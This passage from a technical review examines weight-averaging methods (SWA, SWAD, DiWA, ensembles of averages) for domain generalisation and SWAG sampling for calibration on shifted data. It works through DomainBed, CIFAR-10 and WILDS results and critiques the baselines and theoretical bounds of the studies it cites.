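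Experiments on OfficeHome support the role of variance. Ramé and colleagues measured how much two networks differ by dividing the number of test images that only one misclassified by the number that both misclassified. The more the networks differed, the more averaging their weights improved accuracy over the individual networks. Networks from separate runs differed more than checkpoints from one run. Averaging more sets of weights, up to 60, improved accuracy in both cases, but the averages from separate runs gradually became more accurate than those from one run.

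Averaging weights from different runs worked only when the runs shared a starting point and had fairly similar settings. Otherwise the weights could be too far apart, and their average could do worse than the individual networks. Averaging weights from a single run is therefore safe, but those weights are less varied.

The same measure may explain the poor results of averaging SAM checkpoints. On the artistic images, two checkpoints from a SAM run differed much less than two from an ordinary run, so averaging had fewer separate errors to cancel. If flatness alone explained the gains from averaging, SAM checkpoints should have done well, because their averaged weights were the flattest. Huang and colleagues report that Guo, Jin and Liu, who re-examined SWA, also attributed its gains mainly to lower variance rather than flatter solutions.

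### Noise and displacement in one dimension

The toy model from the first section shows which errors averaging removes and which it leaves. Its curvature and gradient-noise variance are both 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the last weight has a variance of 0.053 (the small-step formula gives 0.05), and the mean of 1,000 successive weights has a variance of about 0.001.

If new data move the minimum by a distance s and have curvature A, the expected loss above the new minimum is

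½ A (variance + s²)

| Data | Last weight | Mean of 1,000 weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.0263 | 0.0005 | 0.0258 |
| Minimum moves by 0.3 | 0.0713 | 0.0455 | 0.0258 |
| Minimum moves by 0.3, curvature rises to 4 | 0.2853 | 0.1820 | 0.1033 |

Without a shift, averaging removes 98% of the excess loss. After the minimum moves by 0.3, averaging reduces the loss by the same amount, but this is only 36% of the excess because averaging doesn't remove the 0.045 caused by the displacement. Averaging reduces the loss more in the last row because the loss on the new data is more sensitive to the same variation in the weight. This is similar to the higher variance that Ramé and colleagues associate with diversity shift.

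A lower learning rate can also remove the noise. With enough further steps at a rate of 0.001, the variance of the last weight falls to 0.0005 and its expected loss in the second row becomes 0.0453, which is as good as averaging. If SWA does better than a well-tuned decay schedule on shifted data, the advantage must come from something this symmetrical model leaves out. The source could be a lopsided basin, or the flat directions in real networks, where a single run stops at an arbitrary point.

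### Training on transformed images

Huang and colleagues studied a case in which averaging improves behaviour on transformed inputs. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, such as photographs rotated by 90 degrees, with the same labels. Ideally, the network would then give the same answer for every rotation, but the noise in SGD keeps pushing its weights away from values that would achieve this.

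Their theory divides the directions in weight space into those that preserve the symmetry and those that break it. It assumes a well-trained network whose gradient noise follows the curvature of the loss, as in the previous section. Under these assumptions, each direction's expected contribution to the loss before averaging is proportional to its curvature. After a long average, every direction contributes about the same small amount, so averaging reduces the contribution by the largest factor in the directions with the highest curvature.

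To compare the two kinds of improvement, Huang and colleagues divide the loss before averaging by the loss after it. They do this once for the total loss and once for the part that comes from breaking the symmetry. As the averaging period grows, the second result divided by the first approaches

(mean curvature of the symmetry-breaking directions) / (mean curvature of all directions)

If this ratio is above 1, averaging improves consistency between rotations by a larger factor than it improves the total loss. Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the ratio for very wide networks. In a synthetic test with four rotations, the bound was about 1.31, and the measured value settled above it. The value fell for larger sets of rotations but stayed above 1.

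They then trained several kinds of network on five image datasets with rotations of 90 degrees. They measured consistency as the share of each test image's four rotations that received the most common label. Three answers of "apple" and one of "pear" would score 75%. SWA raised the average score by up to 8.14 percentage points, with the largest gains on CIFAR-100, where accuracy also rose most. They report that consistency improved by a larger factor than the ordinary loss.

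A network that labels an apple "pear" in all four rotations scores 100% for consistency, even though it is wrong every time. The networks were also trained on the same kinds of rotation used in the test. The results therefore support averaging as a way to reduce random inconsistency under familiar transformations, but they don't show whether it does so under transformations absent from training.

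## Does averaging raise accuracy in new domains?

On the standard test for unfamiliar image domains, averaging the weights of one training run raises a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points over a comparably trained network. Combining several runs adds another 0.2 to 1.5 points. The gains were larger for networks pretrained on billions of images. The recent studies change too many things besides averaging to show whether the gains persist in newer models trained on images and text.

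### How DomainBed tests a new domain

A domain is a set of images with a common style or source, such as sketches or pictures from one camera. Domain generalisation means training on several domains and predicting on one that was not in the training data. For the supermarket camera, this could mean training on photographs from three branches and testing on photographs from a fourth.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed, because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. The procedure is:

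1. Hold out one domain for testing.
2. Split each of the other domains into 80% training and 20% validation images.
3. Train 20 networks with randomly drawn settings, such as learning rate and weight decay.
4. Choose one of them and measure its accuracy in the held-out domain.
5. Repeat with every domain held out in turn, and average the results.

They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 networks.

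Step 4 is hard because there are no labelled images from the new domain. The usual rule is to pick the network with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation images of the training domains. A second rule is to hold out each training domain in turn and pick the settings that work best on the held-out domains. DomainBed also includes an "oracle" rule that uses labels from the test domain, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy with the first rule, 63.8% with the second and 68.9% with the oracle, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of method. The averaging studies below use the first rule.

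Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, pools the training domains and minimises the average loss. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with eight methods, most designed for new domains. None beat it by more than one point on average under any selection rule, so a gain of two points is large by that standard.

Studies of averaging report five of DomainBed's seven datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
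|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | four collections of photographs |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | wildlife cameras in four locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | six styles, from photographs to quick drawings |

The other two datasets contain handwritten digits, and one of them is Colored MNIST, where colour is a misleading cue. Diversity shift dominates in the remaining five, so these scores are weak evidence about correlation shift.

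### How SWAD chooses which steps to average

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) reports two problems with using SWA in this setting. DomainBed's training runs are short (under two epochs for DomainNet), so collecting weights once per epoch or cycle yields very few. On the smaller PACS and VLCS datasets, the network starts to overfit within a few epochs, so SWA, which averages weights from the end of the run, collects overfitted ones.

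SWAD stands for "stochastic weight averaging densely". It adds the weights to the mean at every training step and uses the validation loss to decide where to begin and end:

- The window opens at the first validation loss that is the lowest of N_s consecutive values, counting from itself.
- It closes at the first of N_e consecutive values that all exceed r times the loss at the opening.

Cha and colleagues set N_s to 3 and N_e to 6, with r = 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets. Suppose successive validation losses are

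0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.44, 0.48, 0.53, 0.55, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60

The window opens at a loss of 0.40, because neither of the next two values is lower. With r = 1.3, the limit is 0.52. The loss first exceeds this limit at 0.53 and stays above it for six values, so the window closes at 0.53. All the validation images come from the training domains, so SWAD uses no data from the test domain.

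### What SWAD gained

The table gives accuracy (%) in the held-out domains. All the networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary training has two columns because Cha and colleagues listed previously published scores and also trained their own baseline.

| Dataset | Ordinary, published | Ordinary, retrained | SWA | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
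| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 66.9 |

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD improves accuracy by an average of 3.6 points over the published baseline. Over the baseline they ran themselves, the gain is 2.7 points, and the gain from plain SWA falls from 2.3 to 1.4. Much of the difference comes from DomainNet, where they trained for 15,000 steps instead of the usual 5,000. The longer training alone raised baseline accuracy by 3.1 points, more than half of SWAD's apparent 5.6-point lead there.

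SWAD still beats the retrained baseline on all five datasets, by 1.8 to 3.9 points. Plain SWA beats it on four and is 0.7 points worse on VLCS. Averaging also combines well with some other methods. For example, SWAD raised accuracy from 64.5% to 67.3% when added to CORAL, which trains the network to produce features with similar means and covariances in every domain.

To find out which part of SWAD matters, Cha and colleagues changed the window and the collection interval separately. These runs used a different data split, so the scores differ slightly from those above:

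| Window | Collection | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 of 5,000 steps | every 100 steps | 86.5 | 76.7 |
| Last 1,000 of 5,000 steps | every step | 86.6 | 76.9 |
| Both ends set by validation loss | every 100 steps | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| Start set by validation loss, end at step 5,000 | every step | 87.1 | 77.6 |
| Both ends set by validation loss | every step | 87.1 | 78.9 |

With a fixed window, collecting checkpoints at every step hardly helps. This agrees with the earlier finding that the stretch of training the checkpoints come from matters more than their number. Changing only the window raises the VLCS score by 1.3 points and leaves the PACS score unchanged. Making both changes gives the best scores, perhaps because a short window sampled every 100 steps contains few checkpoints. Some of these differences are no larger than the uncertainty, which reaches 0.7 points for one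 of the VLCS scores.

Cha and colleagues also tried choosing the window whose average had the highest validation accuracy. This scored 86.2% and 78.6% on the two datasets, worse than SWAD's rule on both, probably because the choice fitted the validation images too closely.

### Familiar domains gain too

A method can raise accuracy in its training domains without raising it in new ones. On PACS, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy on held-out images in the training domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered accuracy in new domains from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%.

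SWAD removed about a third of the errors in familiar domains but only an eighth of those in new ones. The toy model in the previous section behaves the same way, because averaging doesn't remove the displacement.

SWAD doesn't need domain labels, so Cha and colleagues also applied it to ordinary ImageNet training. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on ImageNet itself and by 2.1 points on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects in paintings, cartoons and other renditions. It rose by 3.1 points on images with misleading backgrounds, but only to 11.8%. Errors on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions also fell slightly. SWA improved all of these scores by less. None of these tests uses adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes computed to fool a particular network, so the results don't show robustness to deliberate attack.

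### What SWAD's error bound assumes

The bound from the previous section, which Cha and colleagues use to justify SWAD, assumes that one function gives the correct label in every domain. This excludes shifts that change the label of an identical image, though Cha and colleagues note that an extra term could cover this case. The bound also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, so it can apply to error rates but not to NLL, which has no upper limit.

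The term for limited training data is a bigger problem. The proof divides the weight space into neighbourhoods of radius γ and has to allow for all of them at once. If the space is W wide and has d dimensions, there are about (W/γ)^d neighbourhoods, which contribute

√(d ln(W/γ) / m)

to the bound, where m is the number of training images. A ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights. With 10,000 images and a space only ten times as wide as γ, the result is about 73, far above the highest possible error rate of 1, so the bound places no useful limit on the error of such a network. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that this term grows without limit as γ approaches zero and blame the looseness of the proof technique.

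Their second theorem concerns the weights whose worst-case loss within distance γ is lowest. SWAD doesn't compute those weights, and Cha and colleagues call it a heuristic approximation. Their plots of the loss on PACS are more direct evidence, because the averaged weights lay near the centre of the low-loss region for the unseen domain as well as for the training domains.

### Choosing a checkpoint becomes more reliable

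Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, found that SWAD's window isn't necessary. They start averaging at step 100 and include every later step. At intervals they measure the averaged network's validation accuracy, and they keep the average that scores highest. Because their networks keep the pretrained batch-normalisation statistics fixed, they don't need the extra pass through the training data. This method reached 66.5% on the five datasets, against 64.0% for their own ordinary training and 66.9% for SWAD.

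Starting so early goes against the usual practice of waiting until the last quarter of training. Arpit and colleagues tried starting points from step 0 to step 8,000 of 10,000 on PACS and TerraIncognita, and later starts generally gave lower accuracy in new domains. A pretrained network begins close to a good solution, so its early weights harm the average less than those of a network trained from scratch. An early start also keeps the average closer to the pretrained weights, which may itself help, but Arpit and colleagues did not test this.

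On TerraIncognita, validation accuracy stayed fairly steady during training, while accuracy in the new location rose and fell sharply. Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy could therefore easily yield one that performs poorly in the new location.

To measure this, they ranked the checkpoints of each run by validation accuracy and by accuracy in the new domain, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are some of the results:

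| Test domain | Ordinary weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita, location 100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| TerraIncognita, location 46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| OfficeHome, art | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| PACS, photographs | 0.09 | −0.38 |

Averaging raised the correlation in 19 of 22 test domains and lowered it in three. In the PACS photographs, averaged models with higher validation accuracy tended to do worse in the new domain.

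The highest correlations are less impressive than they look, because the rankings agree perfectly whenever both accuracies rise throughout the run. A long average changes smoothly enough to make such a steady rise likely. The agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop training.

Averaging doesn't help with choosing between runs. When Arpit and colleagues compared separately trained networks on PACS and TerraIncognita, validation accuracy poorly predicted accuracy in the new domain, with or without averaging.

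### One run or several

If validation accuracy can't identify the best run, one can combine the runs instead. Arpit and colleagues averaged the outputs of six separately trained networks, first with ordinary weights and then with each network's weights averaged over its own run. They call the second version an ensemble of averages. With both versions and both kinds of single network, we can separate the gain from averaging within a run from the gain from using several runs. The scores are averages over the five datasets:

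| Network and pretraining | One ordinary network | One averaged network | Six ordinary networks | Six averaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50, 1 billion images | 67.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 3.6 billion images | 70.6 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

For ResNet-50, averaging checkpoints within one run raises accuracy by 2.5 points, and an ensemble of six ordinary networks raises it by 2.8. Combining the two raises it by 4.0, more than either alone, though the gains partly overlap. With the two larger pretraining collections, one averaged network is more accurate than an ensemble of six ordinary ones, which needs six times as much computation per prediction.

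Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), the method of Ramé and colleagues, gets its diversity from separate fine-tuning runs but still produces a single network. It averages the weights from the best epoch of each run. Ramé and colleagues compared it with Arpit and colleagues' one-run average under the same training protocol. In one version, the network's last layer started from random weights. In the other, they first trained that layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen, and used it as the starting point for every run.

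| Method | Random last layer | Pretrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Average over one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, selected from 20 runs | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

Averaging the checkpoints of a single run provides most of the improvement, with gains of 2.0 points for a random last layer and 1.5 for a pretrained one. Averaging all 20 runs beats this by only 0.2 and 0.5 points, and averaging 60 runs beats it by 0.5 and 0.9. These further gains fit the previous section's argument that separate runs share fewer errors. However, DiWA uses only one checkpoint from each run, so the table doesn't show what averaging within each run first would add.

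The 60-run figures also benefit from more data, because they combine runs that split the images into training and validation sets in three different ways. An image used for validation in one run may have been used for training in another. Ramé and colleagues give no error range for these figures.

DiWA's advantage also varies across datasets. With a random last layer, averaging all 20 runs scored 48.9% on TerraIncognita, below the 49.9% for the one-run average, because some of the runs were bad. Ramé and colleagues therefore tried adding runs one at a time, in order of validation accuracy, and keeping each only if the average's validation accuracy didn't fall. This raised the score to 50.5%.

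Averaging separate runs helped much more when the training method was CORAL. On the art images in OfficeHome, CORAL scored 64.4% with or without averaging within a single run, while averaging 20 CORAL runs gave 67.7%. This is only one test domain, and over all of OfficeHome, Cha and colleagues found that SWAD raised CORAL's score by 2.6 points.

### Larger pretrained models

In Arpit and colleagues' experiments, averaging one run raised accuracy by 2.5 points for ResNet-50, 3.9 for ResNeXt-50 and 5.0 for RegNetY-16GF, with each network pretrained on a larger collection than the one before. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 are about the same size, so the first increase in the gain isn't due to having more weights. RegNetY-16GF has more than three times as many weights, so its larger gain could come from either its size or its pretraining. The extra benefit of combining six averaged networks instead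 of using one shrank from 1.5 points to 1.0.

Most recent work in this area starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images with captions. CLIP learns to turn an image and its caption into similar vectors. It can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

Averaging is still common in these newer methods, usually alongside other techniques. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (Ding, Liang et al., 2025) fine-tunes a separate copy of CLIP's image network for each training domain, averages the weights within each run, removes redundant changes and merges the copies. The paper reports better scores than earlier methods on five datasets. However, the method also exchanges training images between domains and pushes the copies to change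 in similar directions, so we can't tell from the overall score how much averaging contributed.

*SHED* (2026) reports that CLIPood, an earlier CLIP method that includes weight averaging, did not give consistent gains. SHED, which adjusts for image style, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.7 points on average. The CLIPood result is only weak evidence against averaging, because it comes from a paper proposing a competing method and because CLIPood also changes the training objective.

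*PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) reports the effect of averaging separately, but for a different task, detecting AI-generated images. Its detector, a large CLIP-type network, reached 97.04% accuracy, and the paper attributes 1.37 points of that to SWA. It cautions that the configurations it compares differ in schedule, number of epochs and sometimes training data. The paper also concludes that averaging weights beats averaging predictions, but it compares one large weight-averaged network with an ensemble of five smaller ones, so network size alone could explain the difference.

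The gains from averaging persisted as pretraining grew in the 2021 experiments, and the 2026 detector result suggests that they can persist in CLIP-type networks. Measuring them properly would require fine-tuning the same CLIP model with and without weight averaging, keeping all other settings the same.

### What could inflate the gains

A domain that is absent from the fine-tuning data may be familiar from pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues tested this with CLIP-type models in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar each test image's vector was to the vector of its correct label. This "alignment" strongly predicted whether the fine-tuned model would classify the image correctly. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones. Whether a large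 pretraining collection contained a similar-looking image was a much weaker predictor.

They then divided the five DomainBed datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. Every method they tested struggled on the poorly aligned images. On the well-aligned ones, some methods beat a model trained on the test domain itself. A high DomainBed score with CLIP may therefore reflect what the model learned in pretraining more than an ability to handle new kinds of images. Some poorly aligned images may also be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make them hard for any method.

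The averaged and ordinary networks start from the same pretrained weights, so this alone doesn't explain the gain from averaging. But if averaging helps by keeping the network closer to those weights, it should help most where pretraining already covers the test domain. The larger gains with larger pretraining collections fit this idea. On the poorly aligned images, Teterwak and colleagues found that an older combination of weight averaging and MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, did slightly better than the newer CLIPood. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging on either group of images.

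Tuning is a smaller concern. SWAD has three extra settings, which Cha and colleagues chose using validation images from the training domains. Arpit and colleagues avoid those settings, but they chose to start averaging at step 100 after looking at test-domain accuracy on PACS and TerraIncognita, which gives their method a slight unfair advantage there. Their method still gained 4.0 points on OfficeHome and 2.4 on DomainNet, where they had not compared starting points, so the choice can't account for the whole effect.

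The measured gain from averaging depends heavily on the baseline. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scores between 63.3% and 65.6% on the same five datasets, depending on the number of steps, the settings and the starting point of the last layer. That range is about as wide as the gain from averaging. If a new method uses averaging and its competitors don't, the benefit of averaging can also be mistaken for a benefit of the method. *SelfReg* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by leaving SWA out of its DomainBed comparison, although it used SWA in a separate experiment on PACS.

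DomainBed's ordinary training also keeps the learning rate constant. Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging adds little to a good decay schedule on ordinary test data, so part of the two-point gain in new domains might disappear if the baseline's learning rate fell to zero.

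## Does sampling from SWAG give better confidence on shifted data?

Averaging weights makes many networks more accurate in new domains, but these networks can still be far too confident when they are wrong. Sampling from SWAG should lower that confidence if the sampled networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. In most tests on shifted images, sampling reduced overconfidence and left accuracy almost unchanged. The results are less consistent for fine-tuned networks, and sampling can make predictions underconfident on unshifted data.

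### From CIFAR-10 to STL-10

Maddox and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them, without further training, on STL-10. The two datasets have nearly the same ten classes, but the photographs come from different sources. ECE is in percentage points:

| Network | Measure | SGD | SWA | SWA + temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Accuracy (%) | 72.42 | 71.92 | 71.92 | 72.19 |
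| | NLL | 1.653 | 1.399 | 1.408 | 1.140 |
| | ECE | 21.5 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| PreResNet-164 | Accuracy (%) | 75.56 | 76.02 | 76.02 | 75.88 |
| | NLL | 1.479 | 1.355 | 1.223 | 0.971 |
| | ECE | 17.6 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Accuracy (%) | 76.75 | 77.50 | 77.50 | 77.09 |
| | NLL | 1.131 | 1.005 | 0.971 | 0.871 |
| | ECE | 15.6 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

SWAG's accuracy is within 0.4 points of SGD's for every network, but its NLL is 23% to 34% lower and its ECE is about a third lower. Most of the calibration gain comes from sampling. Averaging the weights alone lowers ECE by at most 1.5 points, and sampling lowers it by another 4 to 6. Weight averaging contributes more to the NLL improvement, accounting for a quarter to a half of it.

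SWAG's calibration error on STL-10 is still large. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, the SGD-trained VGG-16 had a mean confidence of about 98% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on STL-10, although its accuracy fell from 93% to 72%. SWAG lowers the mean confidence on STL-10 to about 87%, which is about 15 points too high.

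Temperature scaling did much worse here than on ordinary test data. For VGG-16 it made SWA's NLL slightly worse, and for the other two networks it achieved only about a third and a quarter of SWAG's improvement over SWA. The likely reason is that the temperature came from CIFAR-10 images. VGG-16 with SWA weights had an ECE of 4 points on CIFAR-10 but 21 on STL-10, and a temperature that corrects the smaller error is far too weak for the larger one. (Temperature scaling had already trailed SWAG on CIFAR-10 itself for VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, so the shift doesn't explain the whole difference.)

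Most surprisingly, with the Wide ResNet, SWAG's NLL was worse than SWA's on CIFAR-10 test images but 13% lower on STL-10. Comparing the two methods only on ordinary data can therefore lead to choosing the wrong one for shifted data.

STL-10 differs from CIFAR-10 in its classes as well as its photographs, because it has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs. Maddox and colleagues kept the monkeys in their scores, so the results reflect both new photographs and a class the networks weren't trained on. They also report zero spread between runs for the two larger networks, which suggests that each of those results comes from a single run.

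### Does confidence fall when accuracy falls?

A method can look well calibrated on shifted data simply because it is always cautious. One way to check is to make the same test images gradually harder and see whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues report accuracy and signed ECE for the ordinary and damaged CIFAR-10 images that they also used in their comparison with HMC. Subtracting the signed ECE from the accuracy gives the mean confidence. The table compares the undamaged images with the most severe of the levels tested:

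| Method | Accuracy, undamaged (%) | Confidence, undamaged (%) | Accuracy, severe damage (%) | Confidence, severe damage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.5 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 90.6 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | 87.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 94.1 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0 | 84.1 | 72.8 | 64.6 |

The ordinary network's accuracy fell by 24 points, but its confidence fell by only 6. SWAG's accuracy fell by about 22 points and its confidence by 17. MultiSWAG's confidence followed its accuracy most closely, with accuracy falling by 21 points and confidence by 20, but its confidence was between 8 and 12 points too low at every level of damage.

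SWAG's excellent calibration on the severely damaged images is partly luck. Its confidence started about 4 points below its accuracy and fell by less as the damage worsened, so the two were about equal near the most severe level. On moderately damaged images, SWAG was still about 3 points underconfident.

The ordinary network's confidence could also change less, because a classifier's probabilities change little when its scores are extreme. A higher temperature would lower that confidence and make it more sensitive to damage. Seligmann and colleagues did not test a temperature-scaled network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of SWAG's advantage a single temperature could provide.

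A similar trade-off appeared in a small regression task, predicting the energy needs of buildings. On ordinary test data, SWAG's NLL was 2.13, worse than the ordinary network's 1.70. On a range of buildings left out of the training data, SWAG's NLL was about 3.7 and the ordinary network's was 7.7. The uncertainties in the second test were very large (1.5 and 7.6), so it only hints at an advantage for SWAG.

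### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If a photograph shows something that was not among the training classes, every label the network can give is wrong. The best result is then a prediction uncertain enough to alert a person. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y)

With five labels, a prediction that gives one label 98% and each of the others 0.5% has an entropy of 0.13. Five equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.61. A threshold between these values could separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the network is less certain about the unfamiliar ones.

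Maddox and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. They sorted the entropies into bins, once for the known classes and once for the unknown ones, and measured how much the two distributions differed:

D = Σ_b (P_b − Q_b) ln(P_b / Q_b)

P_b and Q_b are the fractions of known and unknown images, respectively, that fall in bin b. D is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

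| Method | D (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| SGD | 3.14 |
| Dropout | 3.04 |
| SGD + temperature | 2.98 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

Maddox and colleagues name SWAG and dropout (switching off random units at test time and averaging the resulting predictions) as the best methods, but plain SGD scored higher than dropout and came close to SWAG. The difference between SWA and SWAG is clearer. They have the same mean weights, so the difference comes from sampling, which nearly doubled the separation. But averaging the weights had cut the separation to about half that of SGD, so most of SWAG's gain over SWA only made up for this loss.

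D is also sensitive to nearly empty bins. The formula has no finite value when a bin contains images of only one kind, so Maddox and colleagues added 10⁻⁷ to the shares. A bin with 1% of the unknown images and none of the known ones then adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁷), or about 0.115, to the score. Two such bins would be enough to produce SWAG's lead of 0.17 over SGD. They do not report how often an unknown image has a higher entropy than a known one, which would be more informative.

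The gap between SWAG and SWAG-Diagonal suggests that covariances between weights help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* supports this indirectly. Its method makes the weights in each layer depend on a small set of shared factors, and it detected unfamiliar inputs substantially better than a Bayesian network with independent weights. But the method learns its weight distribution during training instead of collecting checkpoints, so the result may not carry over to SWAG.

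### Six datasets from real applications

Artificially damaged photographs may not resemble the changes that networks meet in use. Seligmann and colleagues therefore tested SWAG and other Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with shifts that occur in practice:

| Dataset | Task | Shift or hardest group | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name one of 182 animal species in wildlife-camera photographs | New camera locations | ResNet-50 |
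| FMoW | Name one of 62 types of building or land use in satellite images | Different years, scored on the worst region of the world | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | Identify one of 1,139 genetic treatments from images of cells | New laboratory batches | ResNet-50 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate household wealth from satellite images | New countries, scored on the worse of urban and rural areas | ResNet-18 |
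| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | The worst group of comments that mention particular demographic groups | DistilBERT |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers | DistilBERT |

DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model. Every network except the one for PovertyMap started from pretrained weights. Seligmann and colleagues used the same data splits for all methods and made ten draws per prediction. Their deep ensembles contained five networks, or four for CivilComments.

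The next table gives accuracy (%), NLL and signed ECE in percentage points for the five classification tasks. A negative signed ECE means overconfidence.

| Test data | Measure | Ordinary | SWAG | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new locations | Accuracy | 70.8 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| | NLL | 1.514 | 1.317 | 1.068 | 1.009 |
| | Signed ECE | −14.0 | −11.7 | −1.5 | −3.3 |
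| FMoW, worst region | Accuracy | 31.0 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| | NLL | 5.439 | 4.913 | 3.446 | 3.243 |
| | Signed ECE | −52.6 | −50.0 | −27.1 | −27.0 |
| RxRx1, new batches | Accuracy | 8.3 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| | NLL | 7.197 | 7.549 | 5.677 | 5.824 |
| | Signed ECE | −26.2 | −30.1 | −6.1 | −7.8 |
| CivilComments, worst group | Accuracy | 42.0 | 44.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 |
| | NLL | 1.455 | 0.872 | 1.416 | 0.819 |
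| | Signed ECE | −35.3 | −18.4 | −34.9 | −18.3 |
| CivilComments, all comments | Accuracy | 91.6 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 90.1 |
| | NLL | 0.207 | 0.396 | 0.204 | 0.388 |
| | Signed ECE | −1.2 | +15.2 | −1.0 | +18.4 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | Accuracy | 65.5 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.6 |
| | NLL | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| | Signed ECE | −6.7 | +3.1 | −5.8 | +4.0 |

On the image tasks, a single SWAG run changes little. It helps most on iWildCam, where accuracy rises by 2.5 points and overconfidence falls by 2.3 points. The gains are similar in familiar locations (1.9 and 1.7 points), so they aren't specific to the shift. On FMoW, SWAG lowers NLL by about 10% but remains 50 points overconfident. On RxRx1, it increases overconfidence.

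PovertyMap is a regression task, so a calibrated model's 90% intervals, for example, should contain the true value 90% of the time. Seligmann and colleagues checked ten such levels and averaged the gaps between stated and actual coverage. The average gap was 38 percentage points for the ordinary network and 39 for SWAG, and both gave intervals that were much too narrow. SWAG's draws were probably almost identical, because averaging draws that disagreed noticeably would have widened the intervals. The deep ensemble reduced the gap to 28 points.

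Seligmann and colleagues trained SWAG with the same learning-rate schedule as the other methods, without the constant or cyclical phase its inventors had proposed. On FMoW the rate fell by 4% per epoch, to 13% of its starting value after 50 epochs. Since a lower rate usually produces a narrower Gaussian, the decay may explain why sampling did so little on some image tasks. They also didn't test SWA separately, so the accuracy gain on iWildCam could come from averaging the weights rather than from sampling.

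### Too cautious on text

SWAG had the opposite problem on text. In the worst group of CivilComments, it halved overconfidence and cut NLL by 40%. But across all comments, it was underconfident by 15 points and its NLL nearly doubled.

In the worst group, SWAG lowered mean confidence from 77% to 63%. Over all comments, where the ordinary network was already well calibrated, it lowered mean confidence from 93% to 73%. Sampling therefore reduced confidence more where the network was usually right than where it was usually wrong. Averaging is supposed to lower confidence most on the inputs that are hardest to judge.

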